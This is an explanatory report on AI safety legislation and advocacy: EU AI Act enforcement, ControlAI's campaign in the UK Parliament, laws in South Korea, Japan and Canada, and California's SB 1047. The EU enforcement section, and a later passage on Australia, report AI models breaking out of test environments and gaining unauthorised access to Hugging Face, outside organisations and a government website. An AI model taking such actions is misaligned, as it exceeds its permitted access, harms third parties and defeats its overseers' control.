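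The Omnibus also extended some exemptions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones and gave more of the enforcement to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The companies got 16 of the 24 months they wanted on stand-alone high-risk systems, and nothing on general-purpose models. Lobbying may not fully explain the delay. The Commission also had a practical reason to wait, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late.

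The status quo favored keeping the general-purpose rules, so their survival was not necessarily a victory for safety advocates. These duties had applied since August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and most of the leading developers had already committed to the Code. Removing the duties meant changing rules already in force, whereas the high-risk rules had not yet started to apply. The Omnibus also shows that advocates may achieve little by amending a bill, since even the rights groups' main provisions, which were in the Commission's first draft and survived every vote, had not taken effect more than five years after that draft.

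### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models were law for a year before the Commission gained the power to punish anyone for breaking them, on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, have a model taken off the market, and fine the developer. Fines can reach 3% of annual turnover, or €300 million for a company with sales of €10 billion.

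The office has few people for this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for those working on AI safety.

A test case had arrived even before the powers did. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, from outside their test environment. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. (OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to a report that Euractiv's *L'UE demande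 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to. Both can be true if the notice came second.)

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor use after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can then face a fine for not answering.

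By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on the same Euronews report. The binding law made a practical difference here, because a company can decline a voluntary request from the British or American institute without penalty.

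The Act may still not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers the models' behaviour during tests. If they are right, the EU's rules on loss of control do not apply to testing, where the clearest cases so far have happened. Advocates might have achieved more in 2023 by working on the wording of that exemption than by defending the whole chapter, though very few people then expected a model to hack another company during a test.

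The Act gave safety specialists a formal role through a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Bengio among the members, along with Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who run organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI. It can advise but cannot impose penalties. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine against any developer of a general-purpose model.

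## Why has support in Parliament not produced a British AI law?

Before the 2024 general election, Labour promised a law to regulate developers of the most advanced AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the aim but did not include a bill. By December 2025 ministers had still not published a draft, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025). Officials said that Britain already regulated AI and that they had to avoid hindering innovation, while campaigners blamed the delay on American resistance to strong rules.

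By July 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had a place at cabinet meetings. Narayan said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that would surpass human abilities generally), because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. Narayan's argument also leaves out the models that matter most in Britain, which companies train abroad and sell there.

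So the government moved away from its promise while the number of parliamentarians asking it to keep that promise was growing.

### From first contact to signature

Most of the supporters in Parliament had signed up through ControlAI, which had no contacts there when it began approaching members in late 2024. Its staff write to members who have never heard of them and offer individual briefings on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. They then ask each member they meet to sign a public statement, and encourage those who sign to speak out and to act in Parliament.

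ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is three short paragraphs long. It says that leading scientists and chief executives have called extinction risk a global priority and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it urges the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A Labour MP who signs is endorsing Labour's own pledge, so the request is probably easier to accept than it sounds.

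In June 2026 lgonza and a co-author published an assessment of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, using ControlAI's figures. By 5 May, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three of ControlAI's staff worked on British parliamentarians, and the group had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Among those who did not already support the cause, about 48.5% signed after a meeting.

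Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different, unconvinced politician, that rate would have produced only about 78 signatures. So a third or more of the 125 probably agreed already or signed without a meeting. The roughly 50,000 British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails. ControlAI estimates that the emails alone brought in five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

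Meetings seem far more productive than emails, but politicians who accept meetings may already be receptive, and the American experiments found no clear effect from briefings by outside advocates. But none of those experiments covered a subject as unfamiliar to legislators as AI safety, and a first briefing on a subject may have more effect than later ones.

The latest published count, in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), is only slightly higher, at "more than 125" at the end of July. The campaign had already passed 100 by December, so recruitment seems to have slowed, either because ControlAI had reached the easiest people first or because it was spending more time getting supporters to act.

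### The amendment on emergency shutdown

By May 2026, the campaign had led to two Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, and a Commons committee had approved another debate. Members can use a debate to press a minister for an answer, but a debate does not change the law. ControlAI's one attempt to change the law was new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled it in March with ControlAI's help.

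NC12 would have allowed regulations letting a minister shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things: that someone or something had compromised an important network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. But under the text of UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations "may" create these powers, so ministers could have accepted the clause and never used it. Their firmest new duty would have been to report every six months on what might cause such an emergency, including "superintelligent AI".

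Government bills nearly always pass, so amending one was a good way to get AI proposals into law, as amending the AI Act had been in Brussels. But a British government with a majority can vote an amendment down.

Eleven MPs co-sponsored NC12, seven of them from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Eight appear on ControlAI's list of supporters. Including Sobel, nine of the roughly 46 MPs who had signed the statement backed the amendment, or about one in five. ControlAI may not have asked the others, but adding a name to an amendment is much easier than voting against one's own party.

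The Commons debated the clause on 16 June 2026, along with many other amendments. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records speeches in favour from two Labour MPs not on ControlAI's list. One of them, Melanie Ward, called the clause a "kill switch" and asked the minister how else the government would get such a power. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments the Commons then voted on. NC12 was not one of them, so it fell without a recorded vote.

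The votes that did take place give an idea of its chances. The Conservatives, the main opposition party, lost a vote for a register of hostile foreign powers by 258 to 151. Reversing that result would have required 54 MPs to switch sides, and ControlAI had only about 46 signatories, from several parties. If the government had expected a close vote, it would also have summoned more of its own members.

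The bill then went to the Lords, where members complained in July that it had an "AI-shaped hole in it", according to *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026). Two peers who support ControlAI, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service covers AI models. At the end of November the government was still promising to pass the bill. No party has a majority in the Lords, so peers could still add a shutdown power, but the Commons could remove it.

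Meanwhile Sobel had moved on to proposing a ban on superintelligence, and in September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The group was smaller than the 93 who had signed the statement at Westminster by May, but it was asking for much more than for a pledge to be kept.

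### Was the campaign unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They disclose this, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They also chose the eight campaigns and decided how demanding each one's request was.

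Several of the comparisons are not very informative. Greenpeace was collecting pledges from voters, and a pro-Palestinian campaign used an online form to sign up 1,152 local councillors in two months. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of parliamentary groups it has built up over 40 years. A 40-year average will look slow beside the first 16 months of a new campaign, when the most sympathetic people are still available.

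Three of the campaigns asked MPs to sign up to a demand. Zero Hour wants a Climate and Nature Bill, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on leaving the EU, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted a climate law. The assessment counts the peers and devolved politicians who support ControlAI as well as the MPs. Counting only MPs, who decide whether most laws pass, changes the ranking.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
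|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |

By this count, ControlAI recruited at the same rate as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge, but it started from a worse position than either. When it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net zero target. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a poll showing that 61% of the public wanted a referendum. Boris Johnson signed it within ten days.

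ControlAI's list is also spread across the parties, which should make it more durable. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight, fell from more than 130 MPs at its peak to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's campaign has done well for three people with a strange subject, though it was not clearly the fastest. The assessment also recommends more funding for it as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. Its cost-effectiveness depends on whether signatures lead to laws, which recruitment figures can't show.

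### What the Big Ask had

The Big Ask is the only one of the eight that ended in the kind of statute ControlAI wants. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, signed a motion calling for a climate bill. The government included one in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the launch, and it became the Climate Change Act in November 2008.

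Signing an early day motion, which the Commons almost never debates, commits an MP to very little. ControlAI's statement may be harder to sign. But the 412 MPs who signed the motion were a majority of the House and must have included many from the governing party, so ministers knew that a bill would pass easily and that refusing one would annoy their own side. By contrast, about 7% of MPs have signed ControlAI's statement.

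The Big Ask also had far more voters behind it. Its supporters sent about 310 letters per MP, while ControlAI's had sent about 15 emails per MP. More than 100 organisations joined the Stop Climate Chaos coalition, and most people already accepted that climate change was a problem, although the proposed remedy was new because no country had a binding national climate law.

Party competition probably mattered as well. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, publicly called for a climate bill in 2006, before the Queen's Speech. If Labour ministers had kept resisting one, the Conservatives would have looked greener than Labour. No main party leader had put Burnham under comparable pressure over AI.

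The campaign may not have caused the Act. A government already worried about the climate might have legislated anyway, and 18 months is quick enough to suggest that ministers did not need much persuading. If so, the lesson for AI safety advocates is less encouraging, because even the most admired British campaign only had to persuade a government that was already half convinced.

### Backbenchers and ministers

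ControlAI has drafted a full bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. It is also looking for an MP to introduce the bill as a private member's bill. Such bills seldom become law without ministers' support, because ministers control nearly all of the Commons' time. Supporters can ask questions, hold debates and propose amendments, but ministers don't have to act on any of these.

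Backbenchers have leverage when they are prepared to vote against their own leaders, but signing ControlAI's statement does not threaten such a rebellion. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions and voted for a referendum on the EU. They lost, but they showed David Cameron, then prime minister, that the issue could split his party. lgonza credits the People's Pledge with contributing to the constitutional change that followed.

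Companies focus on the people who decide whether there will be a bill. The assessment counts 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and industry in government disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The technology department alone held 314 of the industry meetings, or about five a week, and none with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined had 28.

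The comparison exaggerates ControlAI's disadvantage in one way, because it sets a whole industry against a single group. More than 50 organisations shared the 530 meetings, so they averaged at most about 11 each. ControlAI also chose to focus on backbenchers, and the ministerial count leaves out its 160 meetings with politicians. But 530 is a minimum, because the government does not publish meetings with special advisers or informal contacts.

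As the assessment acknowledges, meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence. Many of the meetings may have been about investment or data centres, with no mention of safety law. But a minister who hears from AI companies every day will know in detail what a bill might cost those companies, and may rarely hear about the harms it would prevent.

### International principles first

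On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator with enforcement powers. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". Sobel and three of the other eleven members (Afzal Khan, Sir Desmond Swayne and Lord Alton) were on ControlAI's list, so the campaign had sympathisers on the committee.

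ControlAI wants what it calls a "surgical" bill on frontier systems, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). Parliamentarians who agree that Britain needs an AI bill may disagree about almost everything in it, which makes it easier for ministers to put off. In its 20 November reply to the report, the government stressed the role of existing regulators.

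Ten days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a dangerous point at which it could improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

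- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. When asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, and the government has no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

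Advocates had wanted for years to hear a prime minister talk like this, but there is little sign that their parliamentary campaign prompted Burnham to do so. In the transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), Burnham attributes his intervention to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The institute had written to him the day before that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also cited a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in November. Byrne points out that the four principles echo a report his committee published a fortnight earlier. ControlAI may have helped make such language respectable at Westminster, but nobody has produced a document connecting the group to Burnham's decision. Leicht's advice to put institutes before binding rules looks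 better in Britain than it did in Washington, since this institute had the prime minister's attention when the evidence changed.

There is a reasonable case for seeking an international agreement first, because British law can't stop a company in California from training a dangerous model. Baroness Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that Britain is "completely reliant" on American and Chinese models, and she too wants global regulation. But the EU set rules for any company that sells models there without waiting for a global agreement, and waiting for the G20 gives other governments a say in whether Britain acts. Burnham proposed global principles at the United Nations in September, a few hours after Donald Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue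 for governments*.

The climate bill took two years from the Queen's Speech to royal assent. If ministers wait for the Manchester Compact and an AI bill then takes as long, it will become law in about November 2029, three months after the last possible date for the next general election. A determined government can pass a bill in weeks, however, and Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards before the summit.

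## Do governments pass AI laws without pressure from safety advocates?

In December 2024 South Korea passed an AI law with safety duties for the most powerful models, although no AI safety group seems to have played a visible part. Five months later Japan passed an AI law with no penalties. Canada, where one ControlAI employee met 100 legislators in about nine months, still has no law on frontier AI. These cases suggest that a domestic safety lobby is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a law.

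### South Korea: nineteen bills and one vote against

A Korean legislator first introduced an AI bill in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Bloomingbit's *'AI Basic Law' Passed by National Assembly* reports that the effort lapsed when that National Assembly's term ended in 2024. Members of the next Assembly submitted 19 AI bills within months. The science and technology committee combined them and approved the result unanimously on 26 November 2024, according to the law firm Yulchon. The judiciary committee approved it on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

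Between the two committee votes, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The opposition held a majority in the Assembly, so the government could not have passed the bill alone. The bill probably got through the crisis because the parties had agreed on the text a week before martial law. A bill still in dispute would have had to compete with the impeachment for legislators' attention.

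The South Korean government promoted the AI Basic Act as a way to make Korean AI more competitive and give people reason to trust it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. The OECD (2026) lists provisions for a national AI plan, data infrastructure and help for start-ups, as well as duties on transparency and safety. A legislator who cared only about industry therefore had good reason to vote for the law.

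Korean civil society groups took part mostly as critics. A version of the AI bill that advanced in 2023 would have let companies release AI products first and face regulation later. Rights groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and the final Act omits that principle. The groups also wanted bans on some uses of AI and better remedies for people it harms, but largely failed to get them. Outside pressure may well have changed the text, but it came from people worried about discrimination and surveillance. Korean officials could have encountered ideas about frontier safety in other ways, such as through the second international AI summit, which they co-hosted in May 2024.

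Those ideas appear in Article 32. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. A government decree limits these duties to systems that meet three conditions at once, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로*, an article for ZDNet Korea, explains:

- the developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the system
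- the system uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could seriously and widely affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that computing power, with no further conditions. When the Korean Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the science ministry reportedly knew of no model that met all three of its conditions.

Article 32 is binding, but the penalties for breaking it are also small. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), whereas EU fines can reach 3% of turnover. The minister must first order the company to correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

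The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that the ministry concentrated on guidance instead, and that Amazon's cloud business held this up as an example for other countries. Amazon probably would not recommend the law to foreign governments if it found it very burdensome.

Most of the later changes have promoted industry. An amendment passed in December 2025 gave AI research institutes a legal basis, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy since July 2026, and that companies are still unsure which of their systems count as "high-impact".

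### Japan: a duty to use AI

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed on 28 May 2025, puts the prime minister in charge of an AI headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and requires it to write a national plan. Under Article 7, companies should try to make their businesses more efficient by actively using AI, and they must cooperate with government policy. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which misuse of AI has violated people's rights and gives companies guidance and advice, but the Act contains no fines.

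Japan's main aim was to get people to use AI. In a 2023 government survey, about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Ministers said they wanted Japan to be the easiest country to develop and use AI in. They also cited polls showing that many Japanese people were anxious about AI, but treated this largely as an obstacle to adoption. In February 2025, a government panel concluded that Japan should rely first on existing laws and voluntary efforts, and add legal duties only where those fell short.

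Japan had considered a stricter law, which a group of legislators from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted in February 2024. Under the draft, the government would designate the developers of very large models. These companies would have to test their models for dangerous behaviour, including with outside help, and report to the government, with penalties for failing to comply. Safety advocates were asking for similar rules in Washington and Brussels, but this draft came from inside a conservative governing party. No organised campaign outside the party seems to have defended it when the government chose a lighter law. A campaign might not have saved it, since ministers objected on economic grounds.

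The coalition had lost its lower-house majority in October 2024, so it needed votes from other parties. Those parties could easily support a bill that cost companies almost nothing.

### Canada: a bill that died in committee

Canada came closer than Japan to strict rules, and also started before ChatGPT. In June 2022 the Liberal government introduced Bill C-27, which contained two privacy laws and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The AI act would have imposed duties on "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue for the worst offences, but it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In late 2023 ministers proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. Critics found the bill vague and complained that the government had not consulted the public before drafting it, according to *Canada's AI Playbook* from the Council on Foreign Relations.

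Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, had support from safety advocates. In early 2024, Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio urged the Commons industry committee to pass an improved version quickly, while dozens of civil society groups wanted the government to withdraw the AI part of the bill and start again. MPs had sent the bill to the committee in April 2023. A year later, members began voting on it clause by clause, but they got stuck on the privacy provisions and never reached the ones on AI. The governing Liberals had no majority, so they could not speed up the committee's work. On 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bill.

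Canadian ministers had used the method that worked in the EU, adding rules for general-purpose models to a bill already under way. But the rest of the Canadian bill delayed the new rules, whereas the rest of the EU bill had helped its rules survive.

### A hundred briefings and what came of them

ControlAI began working in Canada after that bill had died. Its Canadian campaign, led by Samuel Buteau, a former safety scientist at Bengio's institute, relies on personal briefings, as in Britain. lgonza and a co-author report that it briefed 100 legislators in about nine months. ControlAI's later count is more than 120, over a quarter of Canada's 343 MPs and 105 senators, and it says it has testified to two committees in each chamber.

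ControlAI's founder writes in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) that "our work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence". The dates support only part of this. Canada's Commons ethics committee adopted its motion for an AI study on 17 September 2025. lgonza's figures cover the nine months to early May 2026, so ControlAI started in Canada in about August 2025. By Miotti's account, it had briefed only around 50 legislators in Canada and Germany combined by January 2026. Most of the Canadian briefings therefore came after the study had begun. An early one could still have prompted the study, since a committee needs only one member to propose a motion. But the motion, as recorded in *Evidence, Number 019* (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, 2025), is about AI, "the challenges it poses, and how it should be regulated",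 and does not mention superintelligence.

The witness list is better evidence of influence. On 1 December 2025 the committee heard from Connor Leahy, who later became ControlAI's US director, and Gabriel Alfour, who helped found the group, according to the House of Commons of Canada. Leahy told members that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders. In February the witnesses included Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, according to openparliament.ca. Neither group had a witness at the US Senate's six oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024. Some Canadian members evidently wanted to hear the case for extinction risk, and ControlAI is the most obvious reason, though Bengio had been making the same argument in Canada for years.

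Advocates who testified did not always set the subject of the inquiry. ControlAI also gave evidence to the Canadian Senate's human rights committee, whose report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, deals largely with jobs, inequality, workplace surveillance and discrimination.

ControlAI is also asking Canadian legislators for more than it first asked of British ones. It wants them to sign a statement that Canada should negotiate an international ban on superintelligence. Its published list of supporters has 13 names from several parties, including the former ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, and one MP who signed for all the members of the Bloc Québécois. Even counting every Bloc member, the rate of support is well below the nearly one in two that ControlAI reports for initially unconvinced British politicians. The stronger request is a likely reason, though many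 of the Canadian meetings were also very recent.

### What the Canadian government did next

Mark Carney's government did not bring back the old bill. In June 2026 it published a national strategy, which Conservatives and independent experts quoted in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* considered "very short on details". The government also introduced Bill C-34, which would create a digital safety regulator and put duties on social media and chatbot companies. The maximum administrative penalty would be C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*.

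Those penalties are serious, but they address different harms. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* justifies the bill by citing dangers to users, especially children, including chatbots that reinforce harmful behaviour. In Ridder (2026), *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, a domestic advocacy group, called the bill a good first step whose effect would depend on the details. In July the bill was still waiting for its second-reading debate.

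The Canadian government has offered money and diplomacy on frontier AI. The strategy gave Canada's AI Safety Institute another C$50 million, and in September Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Carney has proposed a Technology Stability Board through which countries would cooperate on testing models and reporting incidents. It would be modelled on the body that coordinates financial regulators. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, now talks about the "alignment problem" and about AI that "goes rogue", according to *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026).

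ControlAI may have helped make such language normal, but Solomon had stronger reasons to use it. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) describes a week in September when a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of both called for slower development. When Solomon was asked that week whether AI posed an existential risk, he replied, "We take all the risks seriously." The expert he named in November was Bengio. By December, MPs from several parties were interested in setting up a permanent committee on AI (Legree, 2026, *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*). Such a committee would give advocates more hearings.

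### Was advocacy necessary, or enough?

| | South Korea | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocacy | Little visible; rights groups active | Little visible | Bengio and others from 2023; ControlAI from 2025 |
| Government majority | No; opposition controlled the Assembly | No, in the lower house | No, while the 2022 bill was in Parliament |
| Competing aims | Competitiveness, help for industry | Raising low use of AI | Privacy disputes, then less reliance on US companies |
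| Result for frontier AI | Binding duties, very small fines | No penalties | No law |

A government can impose legal duties on frontier developers without much of a domestic safety lobby, as Korea did. But Korea had foreign precedents. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is the one President Biden's order had used for reporting, and the EU had already regulated the largest models. Advocates had pressed for rules of this kind in both places, so Korea's law may have depended on safety lobbying abroad. Japan is a clearer example of a government acting for its own reasons, but safety advocates would hardly count its law as a success.

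Canada shows that a year or so of intensive briefings is not enough to produce a law, but the briefings may still have made one more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong lobby raises the chance of a frontier AI law within two years from 10% to 20%. Four out of five countries with such a lobby would still have no law after two years, and one in ten countries without one would have a law. It would be unsurprising to see a country like Canada with lobbying and no law, and one like Korea with a law and no strong lobby, even though lobbying doubled the chance of a law.

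It's also impossible to tell from three countries which of their other differences mattered. None of the governments had a majority at the crucial time, so the lack of one can't explain why two bills passed and one died. The bills that passed required little of companies and included some benefit for industry, while the Canadian bill included large fines. This fits the legislative logic, but the Canadian bill also contained two privacy laws, and a change of prime minister interrupted it.

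An incident may soon lead Australia to pass an AI law, which lobbying has not done. In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website, and ministers thought the company had disclosed too little, according to 김. By mid-November, they had announced plans for a law requiring independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier developers, with a new regulator to enforce it. They have not yet decided which companies the law will cover or when it will start.

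## Why did US states legislate first, and why has Congress not overridden them?

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had binding rules for frontier AI developers. Advocates' role in these laws is easier to document than in South Korea's or Japan's, at least in California. The legislature's papers there name a bill's "sponsors", the outside groups that formally back the bill and often help write it.

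### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risks before release and be able to switch off any model they controlled. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous economic damage, and imposed duties on companies that rented out computing power for training. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out that the bill contained no licensing system and called its requirements "the bare minimum".

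Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed it, according to Fortune (2024), and so did the state's chamber of commerce. Critics outside business included Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, who asked the legislature to put the bill aside, and researchers at several Californian universities, who signed a statement dismissing its benefits as "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical", according to CalChamber (2024). Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that people could support the bill without finding stories about killer machines plausible.

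The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to the unofficial site California Compute. Legislators later agreed to put a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, appointed by the governor and the legislature, in charge of oversight (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). In late August the Assembly passed the bill with 48 of 80 votes (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), six short of the 54 needed there to override a veto. So 80% of the Senate voted for the bill in May, but only 60% of the Assembly did when it was about to reach the governor. We would expect a drop like this from the legislative logic, although the chambers have different members and opponents had had three more months to organise.

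Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

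These objections can't fully explain the veto, because the law Newsom signed a year later also applies only to the most advanced models and puts most of its duties on the largest companies. The main difference is that it requires much less of them.

### What Newsom signed a year later

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited AI experts to help the state, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California Action, said in the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" for guardrails on AI.

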